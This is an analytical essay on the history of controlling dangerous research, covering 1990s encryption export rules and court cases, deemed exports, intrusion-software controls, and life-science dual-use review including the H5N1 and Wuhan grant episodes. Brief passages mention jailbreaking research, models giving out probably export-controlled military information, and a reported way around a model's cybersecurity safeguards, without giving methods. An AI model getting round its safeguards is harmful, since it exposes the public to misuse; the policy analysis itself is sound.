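The controls would have been hard to enforce even with a better limit on key length. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). A friend put it on American computer networks, and within days people abroad had copies. The next year volunteers in Europe and New Zealand released a much stronger version with a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland. Americans could download it legally, because the law restricted only exports. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world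 were using the program.

The rules also treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* needed no export license, but that a disk holding the book's source code did. The distinction made some sense to an official who wanted to avoid censoring books, since someone would have to type in the printed code. PGP's developers exploited it in 1997 by printing the program's source code in books totaling more than 6,000 pages and shipping them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government had reserved a right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not stop the books.

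Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. The export rules for most software exempted products already available from foreign sources, publicly available software, and the results of fundamental research, which President Reagan's 1985 directive had promised to leave open. None of these exemptions applied to encryption, so officials were denying American companies sales of products that their customers could buy elsewhere. The NSA defended the controls in 1992 by saying that its allies had similar ones and that it approved more than 90% of the cryptographic export licenses referred to it. That percentage omits products that companies weakened in advance, or never submitted, because they expected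 a refusal.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip as an alternative to choosing between strong and weak encryption. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a classified cipher with an 80-bit key. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, and police with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to calls. The announcement followed AT&T's plan to sell an encrypted phone based on DES.

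Almost everyone who wrote to the government about the proposal opposed it, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put the chip in its phone. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the part of the chip's signal that police needed had only a 16-bit checksum to guard against tampering. A user could try random values until a false one passed, then use Skipjack at full strength without police being able to decrypt the call. Few people bought the phones, and foreign customers had no reason to want a device whose keys the US government held. In 1995 officials offered faster export approval for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an authorized third party held copies of the keys, but companies were no more enthusiastic about that.

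Business pressure did more than evasion to end the controls. In the 1970s, Inman recalled, the main buyers of encryption were governments and drug dealers. By the mid-1990s every company that wanted to take credit card numbers over the internet needed it, and the controls limited American firms to selling foreigners encryption that students could break. In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. Commerce let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build in a way for authorized third parties to recover keys, but soon dropped that condition. In January 2000 it issued rules that let companies export mass-market products of any key length to most countries after a single technical review. The rules also let anyone publish encryption source code on the internet after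 notifying the government.

### What the courts decided

The court decisions often credited with this result were narrower than later accounts suggest, and part of what the judges decided did not last. Those accounts say the courts established that code is speech and struck down the controls.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. Its code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything without an added hash function. The State Department still told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for the code, a set of instructions in English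 and his academic paper. Officials dropped the license requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

A federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel affirmed her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint for three reasons taken together: the rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion, and lacked procedural safeguards. For example, an application that went to the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

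The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow, writing that "we do not hold that all software is expressive." The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate harm to national security, so the panel did not have to consider a claim like the one in the *Progressive* case. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that people export encryption code mainly to use it as a tool, and that Bernstein could challenge only the way officials had applied the rules to him. Judge Bright joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

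That opinion is no longer law, because in September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the decision (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on the new rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she found Bernstein had no standing to sue, while his website, cr.yp.to, describes the dispute as unripe, meaning too early for a court to decide. McCullagh (2003) reported that the dismissal came after the government said it would no longer try to enforce portions of the rules.

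Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a license for an electronic copy if it contained code on the export control list. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The holding still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the court did not strike down the export rules. It wrote that national security interests can outweigh the interest in protected speech, found too little evidence to decide whether they did here, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules.

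The Supreme Court never ruled in either dispute, so there is no binding national decision against licensing research code again. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is still a fair guide to what a judge might object to, such as vague criteria and unlimited delays. A ban on AI research would raise a further First Amendment question because it would cover experiments as well as publications.

### What the controls achieved

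Accounts of the controls' failure tend to leave out the effects they had. A company that sold software worldwide had to maintain a strong American version and a weak foreign one, or ship the weak one to everyone. For much of the 1990s, popular American browsers gave ordinary users abroad only 40-bit encryption. Determined users could get PGP, but few people bother to replace the security in software they already have. Inman recalled that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. He attributed this mostly to a lack of demand, so the export rules were only part of the reason. Corrigan-Gibbs judges that the NSA was particularly effective when it used its influence over technical standards to keep out certain strong systems.

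The export controls weakened web security long after the law changed. Companies had built weak export modes into the software that secures web connections, and many servers and browsers kept them. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled part of the network could trick a browser and a website into using export-grade keys. An attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key of this kind in hours with about $100 of rented computing. The FREAK researchers demonstrated their attack on the NSA's public website.

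Inman has since changed his mind about the balance of risks. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now be more interested in how quickly strong encryption could reach companies, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. Hellman had argued in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography was a national security threat. Reviewers who asked only whether a paper would make foreign messages harder to read therefore overlooked the risk from weak commercial encryption.

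### Where AI differs

Opponents of AI restrictions cite cryptography more readily than any other precedent, and it fits some AI research well. Someone can write down a training method in a few pages, as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the file can spread as PGP did.

The comparison is weaker for frontier systems that companies keep private. Zimmermann wrote PGP on a personal computer, and anyone with a similar machine could run it. Training a frontier model still depends on chips and data centers that a government can count or inspect. Public-key cryptography also came from university researchers who wanted to publish, whereas the leading AI companies reveal little about their best methods. A government could limit a company's largest training runs without censoring journals or tracking down files online. But the companies' secrecy also makes their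 research harder to oversee, since the NSA could at least read the cryptography papers that worried it.

Whether a leaky control is useful depends as much on how the harm arises as on the hardware. The NSA lost some intelligence for each foreign government or criminal who adopted good encryption, so it benefited from each year that most people did not bother. It failed to stop the few who cared enough to find PGP or a foreign product. If the danger from AI comes from widespread use, a leaky control could delay the harm in the same way. But if one determined group could cause a catastrophe with one capable system, the control would be most likely to fail against the people it was meant to stop.

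## Deemed exports and the listing of software and AI, 1994–2025

When the Commerce Department took over export controls on encryption in 1996, it already controlled exports of goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover company-funded research, which President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research left out. They also apply inside the country, so an American laboratory can "export" a technique by explaining it to a foreign colleague there.

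### From a list to a license

A laboratory's lawyer has to settle whether the regulations cover a piece of information and, if so, whether giving it to a particular person requires a license. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats these questions separately. The regulations cover a lot of information that can be shared without a license.

Licensing depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, a catalog of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, such as 5D002, in which the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the D for software, and the remaining digits for encryption software. An E in place of the D marks "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on the country, the recipient and the intended use. Items the regulations cover but don't list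 are labeled EAR99 and can go to most places without a license. The list has no entry for general methods of training AI models.

Two exclusions take most academic work outside the regulations. The first covers published information, meaning anything open to the public without limits on passing it on, such as material in libraries, at open conferences or on public websites. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal that will make it public if it is accepted also counts, so an author may share unpublished work with foreign reviewers. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists two exceptions, for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm. Both concern files that do something when a machine runs them, and an inspector can recognize such files without predicting anything.

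The second exclusion is for fundamental research. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, as long as the researchers have not agreed to limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. The results are outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The exclusion still applies if the researchers briefly delay publication to file a patent, or if a sponsor checks that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's secrets. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the research qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

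The exclusion has two limits. It covers only the results of the research, so if a chip company lends a university team its controlled design data, the data stay controlled. And if a researcher, university or company decides to keep a result secret, the regulations apply to that result again.

As with the 1985 directive, hazard makes no difference to either exclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included a question from a hypothetical scientist who wants to send a foreign journal a paper on a subject that needs a license for every country except Canada. The answer is that the scientist doesn't need a license, because the planned publication will make the results public. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American items, often because of military ties, but it says the list's licensing requirements don't apply to collaborations with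 them that stay within fundamental research.

### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department wrote the deemed-export rule into its regulations in 1994. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. The Corson panel had made much the same point in 1982 about visiting engineers and know-how.

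1. A laboratory holds technology or source code that the regulations cover, because nobody has published it and nobody intends to.
2. Someone releases it. Showing a visitor equipment that reveals the technology is enough, and so is a conversation or an email. Handing over object code, the machine-readable form of a program, does not count as a deemed export, though shipping it abroad is still an ordinary export.
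3. The recipient is a foreign person in the United States. Citizens, green-card holders and protected individuals, such as refugees, are exempt.
4. The regulations treat the release as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the list requires a license for that country, the laboratory needs one before the conversation takes place.

An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The State Department's separate rules for weapons are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

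Citizenship is easy to check but a crude guide to risk. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general worried that people could avoid the rule by changing citizenship, and recommended using country of birth instead. Universities objected strongly, and BIS dropped the idea in 2006. In 2007 a committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, told the department that the deemed-export system no longer served its purpose. The committee wanted a shorter list of technologies and a fuller look at each person's foreign ties, but the department kept the citizenship test.

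Under the regulations, a foreign company that lawfully holds American technology can share it with regular employees of other nationalities if, among other conditions, it screens them for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo. Nationality alone does not bar an employee. Employers based in the United States do not have this option.

### One method, three owners

Suppose three teams independently discover the same method for halving the computation needed to train a frontier model. A university team plans to publish it, one company keeps it secret, and another company posts it online with working code.

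Under today's list, none of them would ordinarily need a license to explain the method to a Chinese colleague. The secret version falls under the regulations but has no entry on the list, so it is EAR99. Suppose the Commerce Department decides the method is dangerous and adds an entry that requires a license for China.

| | University that will publish | Company that keeps it secret | Company that releases it |
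|---|---|---|---|
| Do the regulations cover the method? | No | Yes | No, once it is public |
| Explaining it to a Chinese citizen on a work or student visa in California | No license | License | No license |
| Sending it to a laboratory in Beijing | No license | License | No license |
| Who can use it | Anyone | The company | Anyone |

The method is equally hazardous in each column, but the new entry restricts only the version that the fewest people can see. The same would be true of a method that let anyone train a dangerous model on cheap hardware.

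The exclusions for published research fit the purpose of the regulations. Like the Corson panel's criteria, the regulations protect an advantage over rival countries, and a method no longer provides one after it is published. Licensing individual readers of a paper that is on the internet would also achieve little. But the exclusions mean that a company can easily avoid the licensing requirement by publishing. Most companies won't, since a secret that halves the cost of training is worth more to them than avoiding license applications. Universities earn their reputations by publishing, so they have no such reason to hold back.

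A government could stop excluding published information about listed AI methods from export controls, as the United States has for gun files. But a training method is much more like a scientific paper than a gun file is, so the rule would face the constitutional objections that Bernstein and Junger raised about encryption code.

### Intrusion software, 2013–2021

The exclusions matter only if someone can write a sensible list, and the best-documented attempt to list a kind of software research went badly. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 41 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, added controls related to "intrusion software". Each member enforces the agreement through its own law. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members wanted to license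 those sales.

The drafters listed the systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They left out intrusion software itself because controlling it would have turned anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border into an exporter.

The problem was the definition of intrusion software. It covered software that was designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that then either extracted or changed data or altered a program's normal path of execution so that it would follow outside instructions. This accurately describes spyware, but it also describes most exploits, the short programs that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real, because spies and the people trying to stop them use the same techniques. A researcher who explains to a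 manufacturer how an exploit works may therefore be handing over technology for developing intrusion software.

In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. There was a presumption of refusal for items that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because its security staff worked in many countries and the deemed-export rule would also have covered foreign engineers in its American offices. Independent researchers, who often find flaws in their spare time and have no lawyers, would have had to choose between applying for a license and keeping quiet. Either choice could leave a flaw unfixed for longer, giving attackers more time to use it.

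Because the draft exempted published information, a researcher could have posted an exploit online, where criminals could find it, without a license, but might have needed one to send the same details privately to a foreign manufacturer. The draft would therefore have penalized private reporting, which security researchers generally consider safer.

Japan had already adopted the controls. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the legal status of the exploits was too complicated. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws for prizes, and manufacturers then repair them. The harm from one canceled sponsorship was small, but it affected people who were helping to fix phones.

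The United States shelved its draft and in 2016 set out to renegotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the software control to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original listing, and it took effect the following March. The rule allows most exports without a license but still requires one for many sales to governments in countries of concern. Under the final version, whether an export is restricted therefore depends on why people are exchanging the information and who is buying, as well as on how the software works.

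The control was more useful against known vendors. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export permission, so the company had to apply separately for sales outside Europe. But Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, which did not require defining intrusion software because the listing named the company.

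This episode is a fair test of a category-based trigger for AI, although critics had the chance to fix the American rule before it came into force, so nobody knows how much research it would have stopped. Competent drafters with a clear idea of the products they wanted to control still wrote a definition that covered their own defenders. A ban on "deceptive" or "jailbreaking" research would likewise cover AI safety researchers who study how models deceive their users or who try to get past a model's safeguards.

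### Asking the public what to list

Congress tried a more systematic approach in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directed the administration to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. Before listing one, officials had to consider whether other countries were developing it, how a control would affect American research, and whether a control would work.

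In November 2018 BIS asked the public to help define 14 broad groups of emerging technology. One was artificial intelligence and machine learning, and its examples covered most of the field, including neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by reward), computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and planning. BIS said it did not want to extend its authority over fundamental research, so even the broadest list would not have restricted published work.

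The notice drew more than 200 comments. Companies and universities warned that controls written in such general terms would cover voice assistants and translation tools, push research abroad and cede the market to foreign competitors. Many asked for narrow controls on specific military uses. The notice only requested information, and its examples were not a draft rule, so its breadth is weak evidence of what officials intended. It never led to a general entry for AI, and in 2022 BIS stopped trying to sort technologies into emerging and foundational ones.

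It did produce one narrow control. In January 2020 BIS restricted software that trains a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. A license was necessary for every country except Canada. To fall under the entry, the software had to be specially designed for this purpose and do all of the following:

- provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle;
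- reduce variation among the examples by standardizing their scale, color and rotation;
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, to detect the object;
- find the object in new imagery by matching rotational patterns.

A company could tell from this definition whether its product was on the list, which the term "computer vision" would not have allowed. But because the definition was so precise, the control did not cover programs that lacked a graphical interface or used a different kind of neural network. It also did not cover published software. The control therefore hindered science little and very probably gave little protection.

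BIS had put the entry in a temporary series, which it uses while deciding whether an item belongs on the list permanently. It renewed the entry in January 2021 and January 2022, while the United States sought an international control. The second renewal lasted a year, after which the software would drop to EAR99 unless BIS acted again. Meanwhile the techniques changed. In 2023 Meta released Segment Anything, a general model that can outline objects in almost any picture, including satellite images. It was free to download, used a different kind of network, and was not specific to geospatial imagery.

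### China's recommendation algorithms

China's experience looks more successful, at least for the government's purposes. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to stop doing business with Americans through TikTok unless it sold the app, China revised its catalog of restricted technology exports for the first time since 2008. The additions included technology for recommending personalized content based on data analysis, along with speech synthesis and other AI interfaces. To export a restricted technology, a company must get official consent before substantive negotiations and a license after signing a contract. ByteDance said it would comply.

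The new entry gave Beijing a veto over the sale, because TikTok's recommendation system was the part that buyers most wanted. The veto was still useful five years later, in September 2025, when the two governments agreed the outline of a deal and a Chinese official said that it would include licensing the algorithm.

The entry did much less to control knowledge. Companies outside China were already building recommendation systems, and in 2022 ByteDance engineers published a paper describing the design of one. The entry worked because the government was targeting one known company and one valuable product, and wanted to influence a sale rather than find hazardous research. China and the United States also disagree about whether recommendation systems are sensitive. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on foreign companies' use of American chips through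 data centers abroad, exempts commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

### When a model produces the controlled information

In the cases so far, a person developed a technology and somebody then asked whether it was on a list. AI models complicate this because users can ask them for technical information on almost any listed subject. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some of the answers are already controlled, because the legal definitions depend on what information is for, such as producing a weapon or a listed component, and not on who or what wrote it. On this view, a schematic for a missile guidance system needs a license whether an engineer or a chatbot drew it.

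The Law Reform Institute tested whether public AI models give out export-controlled information, working with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items its weapons rules cover. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model gave information that the expert thought was probably controlled in at least one category. This is one expert's judgment, not an official ruling, and the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. The tests show that the problem exists, but not how much the answers could help a foreign military.

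Models learn mostly from public data, but Just Security's article gives several reasons to doubt that their answers therefore count as published. A model may combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains. The weapons rules recognize only certain channels of publication, so information on a public website may not qualify. And an answer to one user is not available to the public merely because the public can use the model.

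The first of these reasons revives the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that public facts can become restricted when combined. No appeals court ever ruled on that argument. If it is right, a developer could break the law without knowing any controlled information, because nobody had assembled the information before a user asked the question. The article argues that the developer would probably count as the exporter, since it decides who gets access, and that civil penalties don't require intent.

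Compliance would be extremely difficult. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the answer also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Refusing every question near a listed subject would make the models much less useful for engineering and science, while a Chinese model might answer the same questions. The article's recommendation to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider what foreign models can already do is sensible, but officials would have to specify which technologies those are.

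The argument also applies inside AI laboratories, where many of the people working on unreleased models are foreign nationals. These models are often more capable than public ones and may lack their safeguards. An engineer on a work visa who asked one about radar could receive a deemed export, even if nobody at the laboratory does radar research. Defense contractors and universities handle comparable problems with technology control plans, which combine access logs, staff screening, training and audits. AI laboratories could adopt such plans without excluding anyone.

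### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department soon used its export powers more directly on AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organizations. Three days later the department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The ban covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States, including foreign national Anthropic employees," according to a company statement that the German broadcaster DW quoted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone.

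According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the government's concern as a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

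The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so the order's legal basis was hard to judge. The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into a chatbot receives neither the model's weights nor its code. Officials may have treated the answers as controlled technology, or they may have used BIS's power to impose a license requirement on a single company by individual notice. If they used individual notice, they did not need a listed category, and nobody outside the government could have known in advance that the models were at risk of restriction.

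Whatever its basis, the order did not match the danger that Anthropic described. If users could get around the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one, and the nationality rule would not have stopped the American. The order also shut out foreign employees who might have helped with the repair. It cut off the supposed danger for 18 days, but only because Anthropic turned the models off for all users.

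The department has not followed it with a public rule on foreign staff. Its November 2026 rule concerns chips and data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also deletes the list's only entry for AI model weights, which the Biden administration added in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced. But officials are still interested in export powers. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael suggested that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

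Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose that laboratories vet staff according to risk so that they can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. This is close to what Augustine's committee wanted in 2007, and to what the regulations already allow foreign companies to do. Vetting could reduce theft of secrets by employees, which is a danger at companies whose best methods are unpublished, but it would not help a regulator judge whether the research itself was hazardous.

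## Life-science review by anticipated result, 2001–2026

For more than twenty years, US officials have asked what a life-science experiment is likely to produce and decided partly on that basis whether to fund it. This approach is more ambitious than export controls, which depend on what a piece of information is and who receives it. The approach grew out of worries about results that nobody had expected.

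In early 2001 Australian scientists published the results of an attempt to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, which are a pest in the country's grain regions. They had added the gene for interleukin-4, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, to the mousepox virus, hoping that it would make the mice produce more antibodies. Anyone reviewing the proposal would have seen a pest-control project. But the altered virus severely weakened the animals' immune defenses and killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, including some that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the same change might have helped smallpox overcome a vaccine.

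### Seven experiments of concern

The National Academies convened a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, to consider how to keep biological research from helping terrorists. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
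2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
4. help a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

This trigger lists categories of results, so a reviewer has to predict a project's outcome to tell whether it is covered. That is easy when the listed result is the project's purpose and hard when it is a side effect, as in the mousepox experiment.

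The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could give advice but not stop a project. The board worked on a definition of dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate life-science work whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Wolinetz (2012), in *Implementing the new U.S. dual-use policy*, wrote that a decade of discussion had produced no consensus on how to define such research, or on whether anyone could identify and regulate it.

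### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The team made three changes to the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, after which it spread through the air between animals in separate cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

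Reviewers could easily have foreseen the hazard because both teams were studying greater transmissibility, the fourth item on Fink's list. The NIH funded the projects anyway, and the advisory board considered them only in late 2011, when *Science* and *Nature* already had the manuscripts.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted until early 2013. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised manuscripts made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had found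 no practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. The board thus reached opposite conclusions about the same experiments in about four months, even though it had the finished results, which reviewers of a proposal do not have.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his paper to *Science*. European rules controlled technology related to H5N1, with exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. Fouchier objected but applied, and officials granted the license in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether he had needed one. In 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, reasoning that the experiments had a practical goal and so were not basic research, and that the paper went beyond what was already public. An appeals court annulled that ruling on procedural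 grounds in 2015, without deciding whether he had needed a license. Kawaoka faced no such demand, because American export rules exclude manuscripts submitted to journals for publication.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The US government published its first general rule on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the papers. The rule, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), listed 15 agents, including the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven effects, mostly adapted from Fink's list. A federally funded project came under review only if it involved a listed agent and also "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect.

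The three verbs require different kinds of evidence. Reviewers can observe whether a project has produced an effect, and the proposal usually makes clear whether it aims to. Only "reasonably anticipated" requires a prediction. A project that met these conditions then required a further prediction. It counted as research of concern only if, on current understanding, one could reasonably anticipate that someone could directly misapply its results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. "Current understanding" protects scientists from being judged in hindsight, and "directly" excludes findings that would need much more work before they could do harm.

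In 2014 the government extended the duty to universities and other institutions that received federal life-science money. *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication*, a guide from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), described the steps of a review. Reviewers first checked whether the work used a listed agent in a form that had not been weakened. They then looked for the seven effects, assessed the possible misuse, and weighed it against the benefits. According to the guide, assessing the risks "requires speculation" about how others might misuse the findings, and the benefits might not be apparent early on. The rules did not cover work with single genes from a listed agent or with computer models of one.

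A finding of concern did not usually stop a project. ASPR expected that precautions would make most such research acceptable. If precautions were not enough, the funding agency could ask the scientists to leave details out of their papers, classify the work as the 1985 directive required, or refuse funding. The agent list kept the number of reviews down and let most biologists ignore the policy. Research on unlisted agents, including all coronaviruses, went unreviewed.

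### The funding pause and the missing referrals

Laboratory accidents did more than fear of terrorism to bring about the next restriction. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped H5N1 in a sample of a milder flu virus, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus.

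In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, and the pause covered experiments that could reasonably be anticipated to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The NIH at first stopped about 20 projects and later let roughly half resume. Some of the resumed projects aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed in order to test drugs and vaccines. The pause had covered them because the adapted virus would be more harmful to a mammal, though not necessarily to humans.

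Officials commissioned a formal study of risks and benefits during the pause, but experts' risk estimates differed too widely to be of much help. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such flu work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Using figures for his own heavily protected laboratory, Fouchier estimated that such an accident would happen once in tens of billions of years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mostly because of different assumptions about how often workers infect themselves and whether they would pass the infection on.

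The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review framework. The framework covered research that officials could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This was, roughly, a virus or bacterium made more transmissible or virulent and likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly in people. The institute that wanted to fund a project decided whether it qualified for review and, if so, sent it to a committee at the health department.

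In the framework's first five years, the committee received three projects. The framework excluded vaccine development and disease surveillance, so the low number does not by itself show that it failed. But the officials who decided on referrals worked for the institutes that wanted to fund the research, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had never given them a standard for "reasonably anticipated". Two conscientious officials could therefore agree about a proposal's science and still disagree about whether to refer it.

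### The stop rule in the Wuhan grant

The NIH placed a different kind of control on one project that it didn't refer. In 2014 the agency gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how bat coronaviruses might infect people, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists there took WIV1, a bat virus they could grow in the laboratory, and replaced its spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter cells, with spikes from other bat viruses. They wanted to learn which of those viruses could infect human cells.

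In May 2016 NIH staff asked whether the 2014 pause covered this work. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and offered to stop if a hybrid grew much better than its parent. The NIH agreed in July and made the offer a condition of the grant. If any hybrid showed growth more than one log greater than that of the parent virus, the team had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to the agency. One log is a factor of ten, so the rule applied when

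log₁₀(growth of hybrid ÷ growth of parent) > 1.

If the parent reached 100,000 units, a hybrid could reach a million but no more.

This is an outcome-based trigger inside a research project, and in some ways it is better than anything in the general policies. The team only had to compare two viruses, which it was going to do anyway. Nobody had to predict a result or agree on how dangerous a virus was in absolute terms.

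The condition didn't specify what to count as growth. In one experiment, the Wuhan scientists infected mice that carried the human receptor for the spike. A few days later, the lungs of mice infected with some hybrids contained far more viral genetic material than those of mice infected with WIV1, in some cases thousands of times more. The difference had mostly disappeared by the end of the experiment. EcoHealth included these figures in an annual report in 2018 but did not treat them as grounds to stop. Its next report, due in September 2019, described mice that became sicker with a hybrid than with the parent virus, but the NIH did not receive the report until August 2021.

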